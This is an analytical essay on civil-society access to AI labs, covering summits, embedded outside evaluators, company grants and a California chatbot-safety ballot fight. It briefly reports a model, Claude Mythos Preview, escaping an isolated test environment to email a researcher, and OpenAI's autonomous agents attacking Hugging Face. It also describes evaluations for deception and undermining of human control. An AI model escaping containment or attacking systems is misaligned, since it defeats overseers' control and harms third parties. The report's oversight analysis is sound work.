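1. Who set the agenda? A lab that asks how it should label AI-made videos has already decided to build the video generator. Guests should be able to add subjects, and the lab should say which ones it refused to discuss.
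2. Is the decision still open? The lab should name the decision, the person who will make it and the date. It should also write down its current plan, so that everyone can later see whether the consultation changed anything.
3. What information will the lab share? Guests need the facts that the decision-makers have, or at least a description of what they cannot see.
4. Who pays whom? A data worker who loses a day's wages to attend is paying to advise a rich company. A fixed fee for each person's time, agreed beforehand and the same whatever they say, avoids this without creating much dependence. A large grant from a lab raises harder problems.
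5. Who may publish? Guests should be free to describe what they said and heard. If the lab may remove confidential details, the guests should be free to say that it did so and whether this affected their conclusions.
6. Must the lab answer? A good arrangement obliges it to reply in writing by a fixed date, accepting or rejecting each recommendation with reasons.
7. What happens if the lab breaks its word? A court, an arbitrator or a regulator may be able to step in. Otherwise the guests can only complain in public or leave.

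The first five mostly determine whether guests can form a sound opinion and make it known, while the last two determine whether the lab can safely ignore that opinion. A consultation that fails on the last two may still change a decision, because people sometimes listen to a good argument. But a group should then spend no more time on it than the chance to argue is worth.

### The AI summits

Governments run the AI summits, so the questions apply to them as well as to the labs. About 100 people attended the first summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, and more than 1,000 attended the Paris summit in 2025. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports that India's summit in February 2026 had a recorded attendance of 600,000 and was the first that people could attend without an invitation.

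Attending India's summit did not give people much influence. Alondra Nelson, a former director of the White House science office, pointed out that the summit coincided with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some people away. On the fourth day, when the heads of the big technology companies attended, the main discussions excluded civil society organisations. Nelson said this on the summit's only women-only panel, which the organisers had put in a distant room for the last session of the last day.

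The decisions were not very open either. At Bletchley, governments published their joint declaration on the opening day, so nothing said there could alter it. At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies made voluntary promises about testing dangerous models. PauseAI later accused Google DeepMind of breaking its promises. The group had no summit body to complain to and held a protest.

Alanoca and Okolo describe the summits' subject changing from "safety" to "action" to "impact" as governments moved away from safety and regulation and towards innovation and national AI champions. They say that sessions on solidarity and the effects on society were never central and now seem to have lost their place altogether. This is some evidence against the claim that talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms. Catastrophe also became less prominent at the summits, and commercial ambitions took its place,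 so safety advocates and justice advocates both lost ground. But the summits are only one case, and the change of government in Washington had much to do with the new mood in Paris.

Alanoca and Okolo want civil society groups to help design the agenda for the next summit, in Geneva, and want support for participants who would struggle to get visas or cover the cost. They have reason to worry about who will speak, because almost half the speakers at a United Nations agency's AI summit there last year came from technology companies.

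### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not yet release a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because it was so good at finding ways into other people's software. During a test, the model had broken out of an isolated computing environment and emailed a researcher. Anthropic brought in 12 technology and finance companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and 40 other organisations to help deal with the danger.

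In *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos*, Scorah and Petras (2026) found no labour unions or groups that hold AI companies to account on the list of those Anthropic warned. They call the warning "laudable" and accept that a cybersecurity problem may need a cybersecurity response. But they object that the companies Anthropic chose stand to profit from AI, while the people who study its risks in the public interest had no part in the response. Scorah and Petras have a stake in the argument because they founded Back Channel, an alliance that wants such groups to have a seat. The list also would not show whether Anthropic consulted anyone privately.

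Whether the omission matters depends on the decision. A union could not have helped Microsoft repair its software, and each extra person who knows about an unrepaired flaw makes a leak more likely. But someone also had to decide whose systems to protect first, how long to hold the model back and what to tell the public. Nurses know which hospital systems they can work without for a day, and their union could have passed that on without learning about any flaw. Anthropic could have brought such groups into these decisions while keeping the technical details among engineers.

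The Mythos release was barely a consultation in Arnstein's sense, even for the partners. Anthropic had already decided to restrict the model, and the partners used their access to defend themselves. That same month, IHRB saw restricted releases to chosen companies as a reason to worry about who controls powerful technology. Releasing the model to everyone would have been more equal but much more dangerous, so the better remedy is to include more people in the decision.

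### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

In July 2026 OpenAI's autonomous agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) applies ECNL's point about timing to engineers. It argues that the problem arose much earlier in development, so outsiders could not have caught it by testing a finished model shortly before release. Apollo wanted evaluators inside the companies, with the same access as employees.

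Dario Amodei promised in September that Anthropic would let outside evaluators in, and Sam Altman then promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first team, from METR, on 15 October. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment, desks and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR may publish its findings and Anthropic cannot veto them, but Anthropic can require METR to remove information in certain categories and decides what belongs in them.

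The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, gives customers' data, confidential legal advice and the design of the models as examples of these categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reports that Anthropic pays METR nothing for the work and that METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their staff. Its money comes from individuals, charities and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute.

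These terms are better than METR's earlier ones. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR had only Anthropic's internal report to work from, and Anthropic could have blocked publication altogether. But Anthropic removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

The deeper access produced a more difficult case on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR said Anthropic had the right to remove "any non-public information", which is much wider than the categories Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier. METR could at least tell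 readers which important evidence it could not discuss.

METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public on the same day. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A captured evaluator would probably have kept that disagreement to itself. Readers still cannot judge who is right, because much of the evidence is missing.

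A British parliamentary committee has tried to obtain the full version of METR's report. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), wrote on 4 December that Anthropic had refused his request because the missing material could help other developers go faster. Byrne replied that this was a reason not to publish the material, but not a reason to withhold it from a committee that would keep it confidential. He asked for it again by 11 December.

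### Outside evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, whose terms differ. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's part looks "a lot like" contract work.

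Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of its arrangement in unusual detail. For six weeks, Transluce staff will review how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating by models. OpenAI must approve each person and covers the computing costs, but Transluce's staff take no payment. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will publish a record of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the committee also hears disputes that executives fail to settle.

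Transluce says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It is also barred from reporting publicly on internal models. This is a serious limit, because Apollo's case for putting evaluators inside companies rests partly on the danger from models that the public never sees. But the board committee will learn what Transluce found in those models, so OpenAI's directors could act on a warning withheld from the public.

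Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people working inside OpenAI will investigate whether models try to undermine human control. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo cannot publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company some control over warnings that rest only on what employees say.

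Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, criticised the arrangements in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), saying that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI made the arrangements voluntarily but thinks they fall short of what Altman promised.

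### The three cases compared

| Question | AI summits, 2023–26 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Embedded evaluators, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the agenda? | Host governments, with much influence from industry | Anthropic | Labs and evaluators negotiated it; METR sets its own priorities within one OpenAI training run |
| Was the decision still open? | Hardly; governments issued the Bletchley declaration on the first day | Partners could repair their software, but Anthropic had already restricted the model | Partly; evaluators see models early but cannot stop a release |
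| What information did outsiders get? | Public sessions; in India, civil society missed the main talks with company heads | Partners got the model; everyone else got the announcement | Internal models, tests and training records, within limits |
| Who paid whom? | Critics want help with costs in Geneva | Partners gained early protection | METR takes no fee from Anthropic, nor Transluce from OpenAI |
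| Who may publish? | Anyone, about what they could attend | Anthropic chose what to reveal, after a leak | Evaluators, once the lab has removed confidential material |
| Must the lab answer? | No | No | Only in part; Transluce can take disputes to a board committee |
| What if it breaks its word? | Bad publicity | Bad publicity | Evaluators can protest or leave |

The evaluators do best on almost every question but still have no way to enforce an agreement on safety. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close friends at AI companies and that it works in a building that also houses lab employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would disqualify some METR staff from auditing Anthropic.

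Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison makes the present arrangement look better than it is, because Anthropic can dismiss its evaluators, which a bank cannot do to its examiners. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December to propose how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence. A law that gave evaluators a right of entry would answer Gyges's strongest objection.

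Gyges was writing a month before Anthropic announced the terms. METR has since disagreed with the company publicly, which counts against the idea that its friendships keep it quiet. The disagreement also shows how an evaluator without formal power can have an effect. According to NPR, METR's report on Anthropic's research has prompted calls for new regulation. Influencing a company through public opinion in this way depends on the right to publish, so an evaluator should give up almost any other term before that one.

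### Access for engineers, and for everyone else

No data worker or neighbour of a data centre has anything like METR's desks and laptops. OpenAI's four assessments cover how models behave and how the company monitors them, but not the pay of the people who label its data or the pollution from its power supply. This partly reflects a difference in the work, since an evaluator cannot study a hidden model from outside, whereas labellers already know what their own jobs are like. But a labeller in Nairobi cannot see the contract between the lab and the contractor, and that contract may explain why the job is so badly paid.

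Data workers and people living near data centres could have comparable access. An association of data workers would choose the auditors, a foundation would pay them, and the lab would open its supplier records to them. Before the auditors published, the lab could remove users' data and the workers could remove anything that revealed their identities. Residents could choose an engineer with a right to see a data centre's running hours, emissions and water use. METR's terms at Anthropic are already more intrusive than either arrangement.

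The neighbours of a data centre, however, can have a legal remedy that the evaluators lack. The NAACP could sue xAI under the Clean Air Act, but METR cannot sue Anthropic for ignoring a warning. The evaluators inside the labs have better information, with thousands of internal records, while people in Southaven had to rely on drones and satellites to find out what xAI was doing. A law on AI safety could give outsiders both a right to information and a right to a reply.

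### The labs' reasons for keeping the circle small

Labs have good reasons not to tell outsiders everything. Anthropic says that some of its safety information could help malicious people, and that some is commercially sensitive, including details of its computing power and training. Commercial secrecy is also partly a safety measure, because a method that helps a less careful rival build stronger models sooner could put everyone in more danger. This is a good argument for withholding a training technique, but a poor one for withholding what staff are paid. Electricity use falls in between, since it reveals roughly how much computing power a lab has, but neighbours have a strong interest in knowing it and a large power plant is hard to hide.

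Security justifies some checks on visitors. OpenAI screens Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, as most companies would. A lab could use the same power to keep out a well-known critic. It can show that it isn't doing so by giving its reasons when it rejects someone and letting the outside group name a replacement.

The best defence of what Anthropic did with Mythos is the need to act quickly. When a model can break into important systems, somebody else may find the same flaws during a month spent recruiting a representative panel. But labs expect more models like this one, and they could recruit the panel now, agree on rules for secrecy and consult it in the next emergency. Most of the decisions that justice advocates care about are also much slower. Labs negotiate labelling contracts and plan data centres over months, which leaves plenty of time for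 consultation.

The hardest problem is who should speak for the public. A general-purpose model affects people in every country, and labs are right that no organisation can speak for all of them. Groves and her colleagues found little agreement among researchers about who "the public" is. Asking users leaves out everyone else a system affects, and asking civil society groups favours those with offices in San Francisco or Brussels.

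Who should be consulted depends on the decision. For working conditions, the natural representatives are people the workers elect, such as the officers of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, who can speak for their members though not for the whole trade. A question of values, such as how a chatbot should discuss religion, suits a citizens' jury chosen by lottery. For a power plant, participation should depend on where the pollution goes. In Southaven, a hearing for Mississippi residents alone would have left out the people across the state line in Tennessee.

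## Taking company money and negotiating laws with companies

A group that attends a fruitless consultation loses only time. It has more to lose once it has used a company's grant to hire staff or endorsed a bill that the company helped write.

Company money can change what a group says even if nobody at the company asks for anything. A director who must renew a grant next year may cut a critical paragraph for fear of how the donor might react, and colleagues may never learn why. The company may also use the group's name to make an unrelated project look respectable. A group that negotiates a bill with a company can lose allies who oppose the bill. But a grant can pay for work that nobody else will fund, and a joint bill can win over a company that would otherwise lobby against any law.

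### Grants to charities and a teachers' union

In July 2025 OpenAI promised $50 million to nonprofits and community organisations. When applications opened in September, OpenAI (2025) said the grants would be unrestricted, so recipients could spend them on rent or salaries as well as on specific projects. According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026), nearly 3,000 organisations applied. The foundation gave $40.5 million to 208 of them in December, later gave out the remaining $9.5 million, and committed another $50 million for 2026.

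The average grant in the first round was about $195,000. Grantable's *OpenAI A People-First AI Fund Grant*, an entry in a grants directory, lists an annual budget range of $500,000 to $10 million for applicants. An average grant would equal 39% of a year's budget for the smallest eligible charity, which could make it dependent on the money, but only 2% for the largest.

Unrestricted money protects a charity because the donor cannot steer a project by choosing which parts to fund. It protects the charity less when the grant runs out and the charity wants another. Like Anthropic's early investors, the donor also has an interest in the company's success. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Foundation to Disburse $40.5 Million in Grants to Nonprofits* reported that the foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth $130 billion in December 2025. The campaign group Public Citizen has objected that Sam Altman sits on the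 foundation's board while running the company.

The fund probably influences civil society more by choosing whom to support than by asking anything of them. OpenAI said it was particularly interested in creative uses of AI. The fund's second round supported Dollar For, which helps low-income patients get medical bills forgiven and hopes AI will help it eliminate $1 billion of debt. Another grant went to the Lenfest Institute for Journalism, to train local reporters to use AI tools. These projects are useful, but years of such grants could skew civil society, much as critics fear Anthropic's wealth will skew safety work. The journalism grant is the most awkward, since local newsrooms also report on AI companies. None of this shows that a recipient has softened its position on AI labs, and many recipients probably had no such position.

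Unions have taken company money too. In 2025 OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic paid for an academy where the American Federation of Teachers trains teachers to use AI. The union gets training its members may need and some influence over what they learn, while the companies get a respected partner in education. A union funded by members' dues can survive losing a grant, so lending its name to the companies may be a bigger concern than depending on their money. When OpenAI opened its charity fund that September, it said that conversations with the union and other groups had informed the fund.

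In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla argued that large technology companies fund universities much as tobacco companies did: to look socially responsible, to influence research and events, and to find academics who could be useful to them. The comparison is about the companies' methods, so it can hold even if AI is less harmful than cigarettes. It is a good reason to check whether a grant has affected a researcher's work, but it doesn't show that any particular grant has.

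According to a 2026 news report summarised in AInauten's *AI companies know they have an image problem*, labs have since extended their spending to policy papers and think tanks, as polls show growing public disapproval of AI. When the report appeared, OpenAI had just published a paper proposing a new social contract built on "people-first ideas". A company is entitled to publish its views under its own name, but readers are more likely to be misled when a think tank publishes them without saying who paid.

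### Subpoenas to OpenAI's critics

Groups that refuse company money can still face pressure from companies. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, to several small nonprofits that had criticised its move towards a for-profit structure, including CANI and the AI policy group Encode. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, OpenAI suspected that wealthy rivals were backing its critics. Nathan Calvin of Encode said OpenAI seemed unable to believe that Encode's staff "actually care about this". Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, said the aim was to expose conflicts of interest.

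It is fair to ask who funds a campaign, and critics of AI safety groups often do. But answering a subpoena is expensive for a nonprofit with a handful of staff, which may need to hire lawyers and search its files, while OpenAI can easily pay for both. Other small groups may then decide that criticising the company is too risky. A nonprofit can remove much of the excuse for such a demand by publishing a list of its donors before anyone asks.

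### The California child safety measure

The best-documented case of a joint bill involves Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families. In 2025 it co-sponsored a California bill to restrict chatbots for children. OpenAI's lobbyists and other industry groups opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. The nonprofit titled its response *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025).

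Common Sense then planned to take its own measure to the voters. OpenAI filed a rival measure on 5 December, according to Ballotpedia's *California AI Companion Chatbot Regulations Initiative (2026)*. CalMatters (2026) reported that OpenAI's version mostly repeated existing law, while the Common Sense version would have banned children from using some AI systems. Under both texts, only the measure with more votes would take effect.

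On 9 January 2026 the two sides announced a single measure instead. James Steyer, the founder of Common Sense, said they did not want to confuse voters and that he would pursue protections through the legislature or the ballot. Common Sense Media (2026) described itself as the measure's author, but legally the joint text was an amendment to OpenAI's December filing, and the lawyer who had filed for OpenAI remained the official proponent.

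The *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026) would have made companies estimate users' ages, offer parental controls, alert parents to signs of self-harm and pay for a yearly independent audit. It would also have banned advertising targeted at children. Common Sense accepted weaker enforcement in exchange for these provisions. Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026) reported that enforcement by the attorney general had replaced the right to sue that was in the nonprofit's original text.

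Other child safety and consumer groups objected within weeks. Two of them, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) and Tech Oversight California, wrote to legislators that the measure would shield companies from liability for harm to children's mental health. John Bennett of CITED also complained that Steyer had negotiated alone, leaving out groups that had been working with him on legislation. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* quotes Bennett as puzzled that Common Sense had not started with a stronger demand and bargained down.

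The measure's text supports much of their complaint. It defined the "severe harm" that companies would have had to assess as significant physical injury, which leaves out depression or dependence on a chatbot. Separate clauses covered eating disorders, sexual content and emotional manipulation, so the measure was broader than that definition suggests. Families could still have sued individually under other state laws, but only the attorney general could have enforced the new duties. The full audit reports would have been confidential. The legislature could have amended the measure only by a two-thirds vote in each house, and only to further the measure's purposes, a serious drawback in a law about a fast-changing technology.

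State officials cleared the measure for signature gathering on 10 February. Two days later, Encode and the children's group Fairplay welcomed OpenAI's decision not to go ahead and promised to oppose any bill that copied the measure (Fairplay, 2026). In mid-March, the privacy group EPIC (2026) and a coalition of other groups were still asking OpenAI to withdraw it fully.

OpenAI had meanwhile pledged $10 million to advance the measure, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding*. The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition asked child safety groups to endorse a set of policies without telling them that OpenAI funded the coalition. Futurism reported that lawyers working for OpenAI had founded it. One nonprofit leader said the discovery left "a very grimy feeling", according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*. Months earlier, OpenAI had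 used subpoenas to find out who was funding its critics.

Legislators then wrote a different bill, SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September. It is called Adam's Law, for Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT.

| | Joint ballot measure, January 2026 | Adam's Law, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harms | Risk assessments covered severe physical injury; separate clauses covered sexual content, eating disorders and manipulation | Companies must take reasonable measures against self-harm content, romantic role play, excessive flattery and manipulation, among other things |
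| Enforcement | Attorney general only, with penalties up to $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 for wilful misconduct or false information | Companies can be liable for failing to take reasonable measures |
| Time limits | Parents could set them | The law imposes them on minors |
| Later changes | Two-thirds of each house | An ordinary bill |

Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, describes the law's time limits and its duty to alert parents. The companies also shaped this law. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, reports that OpenAI negotiated with the bill's authors, sometimes heatedly, and that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon took part too. Anthropic won an exemption because it does not allow users under 18.

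On 28 August, three days before the bill passed, legislators narrowed the situations in which families could sue. OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom that same day that it "strongly supports" the bill. Altman had reportedly tried to lobby the governor, though someone familiar with the matter told Gizmodo that the two had not spoken directly that week. The timing is consistent with a late bargain, but also with OpenAI endorsing a bill it already expected to pass.

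### What Common Sense gained and lost

The January deal may have made it harder for OpenAI to fight the later bill. A year before its letter of support, OpenAI had warned Newsom that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety. But it publicly backed age checks, audits and parental alerts in January, so opposing them in August would have looked inconsistent. In its letter of support to Newsom, OpenAI cited its "leadership" on the joint measure.

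Other pressures were pushing OpenAI the same way. By March, at least seven families were suing it over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations, according to EPIC. Some advocates thought the company feared a ban on young users like Australia's ban on social media for under-16s. Google, Meta and Amazon negotiated over the law without having signed the January deal, so the deal was not necessary to get companies to negotiate.

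The deal does not seem to have silenced the nonprofit. In March, Steyer praised the legislators for "doing what the industry has refused to do" in Common Sense Media's *Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids* (2026). In May, he supported both SB 1119 and its companion bill in the other house, according to Common Sense Media's *Statement on California Assembly Passage of AB 2023* (2026). Attacking "the industry" is easier than attacking a partner by name, but his support for a stronger law mattered more.

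The clearest loss was the trust of allies. Their opposition may have produced much of the benefit, because it made the weak version harder to pursue and kept a stronger one possible. If every group had signed in January, California might have ended up with rules that needed a two-thirds vote to improve. This is a reason for some groups to stay out of a negotiation even when they hope it succeeds.

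### What research on regulatory capture can prove

Critics would count much of this episode as regulatory capture. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), is the most ambitious recent attempt to document capture by AI companies. Seven experts met weekly for more than ten months to discuss news reports, then listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to funding research and "ethics washing". The researchers applied the list to 100 news articles, 25 drawn at random from a set the experts had collected and 75 from Reuters coverage around three AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act.

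Two people coded each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same mechanisms for 44, and entirely different ones for 35. They then discussed their disagreements and dropped any label they could not agree on, which left 249 examples of capture. The most common kinds were attempts to influence public debate or research, and evasion of the law, including openly disregarding it or interpreting it in self-serving ways. The most common justification, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16% of the articles.

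These figures do not measure how much capture there is. The researchers chose the Reuters articles partly by searching headlines for terms such as "antitrust", "regulat" and the names of large companies. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the experts' articles but only 3% of those from Reuters, so the result depends heavily on who collects the articles. The low initial agreement between coders suggests the categories are hard to apply, although discussion may have corrected many mistakes.

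The definition is also very broad. It covers companies that ignore privacy law, although breaking a law is not the same as capturing the regulator that enforces it. It also covers governments "adopting industry framing", and a coder may struggle to tell whether an official gave in to a company or agreed with it. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their study is mainly descriptive and cannot show that any mechanism changed a regulation. The study is most useful as a list of things to look for. To establish capture in the case of Adam's Law, someone would have to compare successive drafts, find out who asked for each change, and judge whether each one served children or only the companies.

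### Terms that protect independence

Some critics would avoid the problem by refusing company money. Dylan Baker and Alex Hanna of DAIR, Gebru's institute, argue in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that AI in the public interest needs research free from corporate influence. They think companies drop their ethical commitments when these get in the way of profitable contracts. Refusing the money is sensible for a group whose main work is criticising labs, but it is harder on a small charity that helps patients with medical debt, which may gain a lot from a grant and have little reason ever to confront OpenAI.

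A group that does accept money should first limit the share of its income that comes from any one company. Under a 10% cap, a charity would need an annual income of at least $1.95 million to accept an average grant from OpenAI's fund in a single year. The cap should also cover money from company foundations and from employees whose wealth is in company shares. A cap works only if the group could lose the money without laying anyone off, so it is safer to spend a grant on a project that can end than on permanent staff.

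As in a consultation, a company that funds a group may need to check the group's reports for confidential data, but the contract should not give the company a right to approve publications or delay them indefinitely. The group should publish the contract, including the amount, the dates and any promise not to disparage the donor. The child safety groups that endorsed OpenAI's coalition could not weigh OpenAI's interests because they did not know the company was funding it.

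Self-censorship is harder to prevent by contract because it leaves no evidence. A group can commit in advance to criticising the donor, for example by promising a yearly public assessment of the company, written by someone with no stake in the grant. It could also publish a list of the positions it held before taking the money, so that outsiders can notice if it drops one.

There is little evidence that such terms work. Birhane and colleagues recommend similar safeguards, including disclosure and binding rules on contacts between officials and industry, drawn from tobacco control and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They do not test these safeguards, and they admit that civil society has often failed to restrain tobacco, drug and oil companies. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic is consistent with the view that refusing company money protects independence, but METR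 might have been just as frank if it had taken a grant.

A group negotiating a bill needs other protections. It should show its allies the draft before signing, keep the right to support a stronger bill, and control the official filing. If a lawyer for Common Sense had been the proponent of the California measure, OpenAI could still have stopped paying for the campaign, but Common Sense would have decided what happened to the measure.

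## Building alliances between safety groups and justice groups

Common Sense Media angered groups it already worked with, whereas most safety groups and justice groups have never worked together. Many of them think the other side's main concern is mistaken. But they criticise the same few companies and often want the same laws, so people on both sides have argued for an alliance.

### The case for an alliance

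Gideon Futerman, who came to AI from the politics of solar geoengineering, made the political case for an alliance in 2023. He argued that AI does harm only because developers build it and give it the power to do harm, and that a few companies make those choices unchecked. He thought this was true whether language models are crude imitators of text or close to superintelligence, since even a crude system could start a catastrophe if a government connected it to nuclear weapons. He called opposing the companies a "shared battle" and wanted safety and justice groups to slow research, deflate hype and demand public scrutiny.

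He also thought justice advocates had understood corporate power better, while safety advocates brought urgency and a willingness to restrict research before it became a product. He pointed out that a smaller and poorer coalition had held back solar geoengineering for at least a decade.

Futerman is right that safety and justice groups face the same opponents, but the two groups may still need different remedies. A company can pay its data workers well without making its models any easier to control. Deflating hype is also awkward for safety advocates, because they ask the public to believe that AI may soon be extremely powerful.

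*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) disputes the stereotype of two camps, one that cares about inequality and blames society and another that cares about extinction and sees a technical problem. Real people overlap, disagree with their own side or fit neither description. The paper finds that both groups generally think technology companies neglect ethics, and that both have supported many of the same policies. It warns that when people sort themselves into two blocs, there are fewer "surprising validators", whose support is persuasive because it is unexpected. Examples could include a union leader who warns about loss of control or a safety researcher who testifies about data workers' pay.

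Bristow and colleagues acknowledge that the differences are real. The biggest is over how likely AI is to escape human control, which affects how much money each side thinks the problem deserves and whether it trusts the other's motives. Allies can set this disagreement aside while they campaign for the same rule, but they have to face it when they divide a budget.

### Four ways of handling the divide

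Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who found little contact between AI safety and AI ethics research, describe four ways people handle the tension between the two fields.

In **radical confrontation**, people try to discredit the other side. For example, some critics have claimed that all concern about AI alignment is rooted in eugenics, and some safety advocates have dismissed work on bias as "pet issues". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think confrontation can expose assumptions about whose evidence counts when it is done carefully, but careless confrontation drives away newcomers and people with mixed views.

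**Disengagement** means refusing to discuss the disagreement, often in the name of neutrality. For example, a safety researcher who is asked whether her method helps people harmed by AI today might answer that she only does technical work. This avoids an argument but leaves each side with a caricature of the other.

Under **compartmentalised coexistence**, the two sides share a conference or a panel but work separately. One team might handle fairness and another alignment, with nobody checking how their work interacts. Problems that concern both teams, such as safety filters that harm people who speak African American English, then go unnoticed.

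The fourth way, **critical bridging**, is to set out the disagreements and work together on selected problems. For example, two teams could test the same model, one checking whether it helps with weapons and the other whether it discriminates, and then agree on a standard for releasing it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour this approach. They would start with problems both fields already study, such as transparency and weak governance, and leave aside the harder task of reconciling the two sides' philosophies.

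Their evidence is that the two fields' research overlaps. They have not tested whether bridging the fields leads to better rules. Groups that merely coexist can still sign the same letter or lobby for the same bill, so campaigners often don't need to bridge their differences until somebody has to define a safe model.

### What moves people to act

An alliance also has to decide what to talk about in public. Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial on this question in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. Participants read about harms from AI, and the researchers then measured how willing they were to act. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which made it harder to switch afterwards to a measure that gave better-looking results.

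Environmental harm scored highest, at 100. Job loss scored 58, harm to relationships 38, and human extinction 14, the lowest score. These are index points, so a score of 14 does not mean that only 14% of people would act to prevent extinction. The trial measured some behaviour as well as intentions, since more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end.

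Job loss was the second most common concern about AI in a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, but in the British trial it moved people to act much less than environmental harm did. Social Change Lab has also found that autonomous weapons are the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*.

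The trial is good evidence about which subject to raise first with a British audience, but it doesn't show that someone who signs a petition about water would later support limits on training models. The same trial may also produce different results now, because it took place before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July and before the heads of several labs called for a slowdown in September.

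Advocates of leading with local harms often compare PauseAI's largest protest, which drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, with a petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. The petition gathered more than 1,800 signatures in the same period, and the project did not go ahead.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. Marching through London in winter takes most of a day, far longer than the minute it takes to sign a petition. The Pennsylvania petition is also one success picked from hundreds of local campaigns. Many of the London marchers had come because of data centres, water or artists' work, so the march was not a clean test of the extinction message.

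Comparing one petition with another would be fairer. The 2023 letter asking labs to pause for six months gathered more than 30,000 signatures, about 17 times as many as the Pennsylvania petition, and no lab paused. The letter drew signatures from the whole world rather than one town, so its higher count doesn't show that extinction is the more popular cause. But the comparison suggests that a few people can win when they live near a project and a local body, such as a county planning board, can stop it, and the campaign for a pause has no equivalent body.

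### Joint campaigns in 2025 and 2026

The largest justice coalition formed without the best-known safety campaigns, PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute. In July 2025 the AI Now Institute and more than 90 other organisations launched the People's AI Action Plan to oppose the White House's plan, which they said served the technology industry. Members included the Service Employees International Union, the civil rights group Color Of Change, DAIR, Public Citizen and Memphis Community Against Pollution. The coalition demanded policy that put jobs, public services, children's safety and clean energy before company profits, and left each member to work out the details in its own field.

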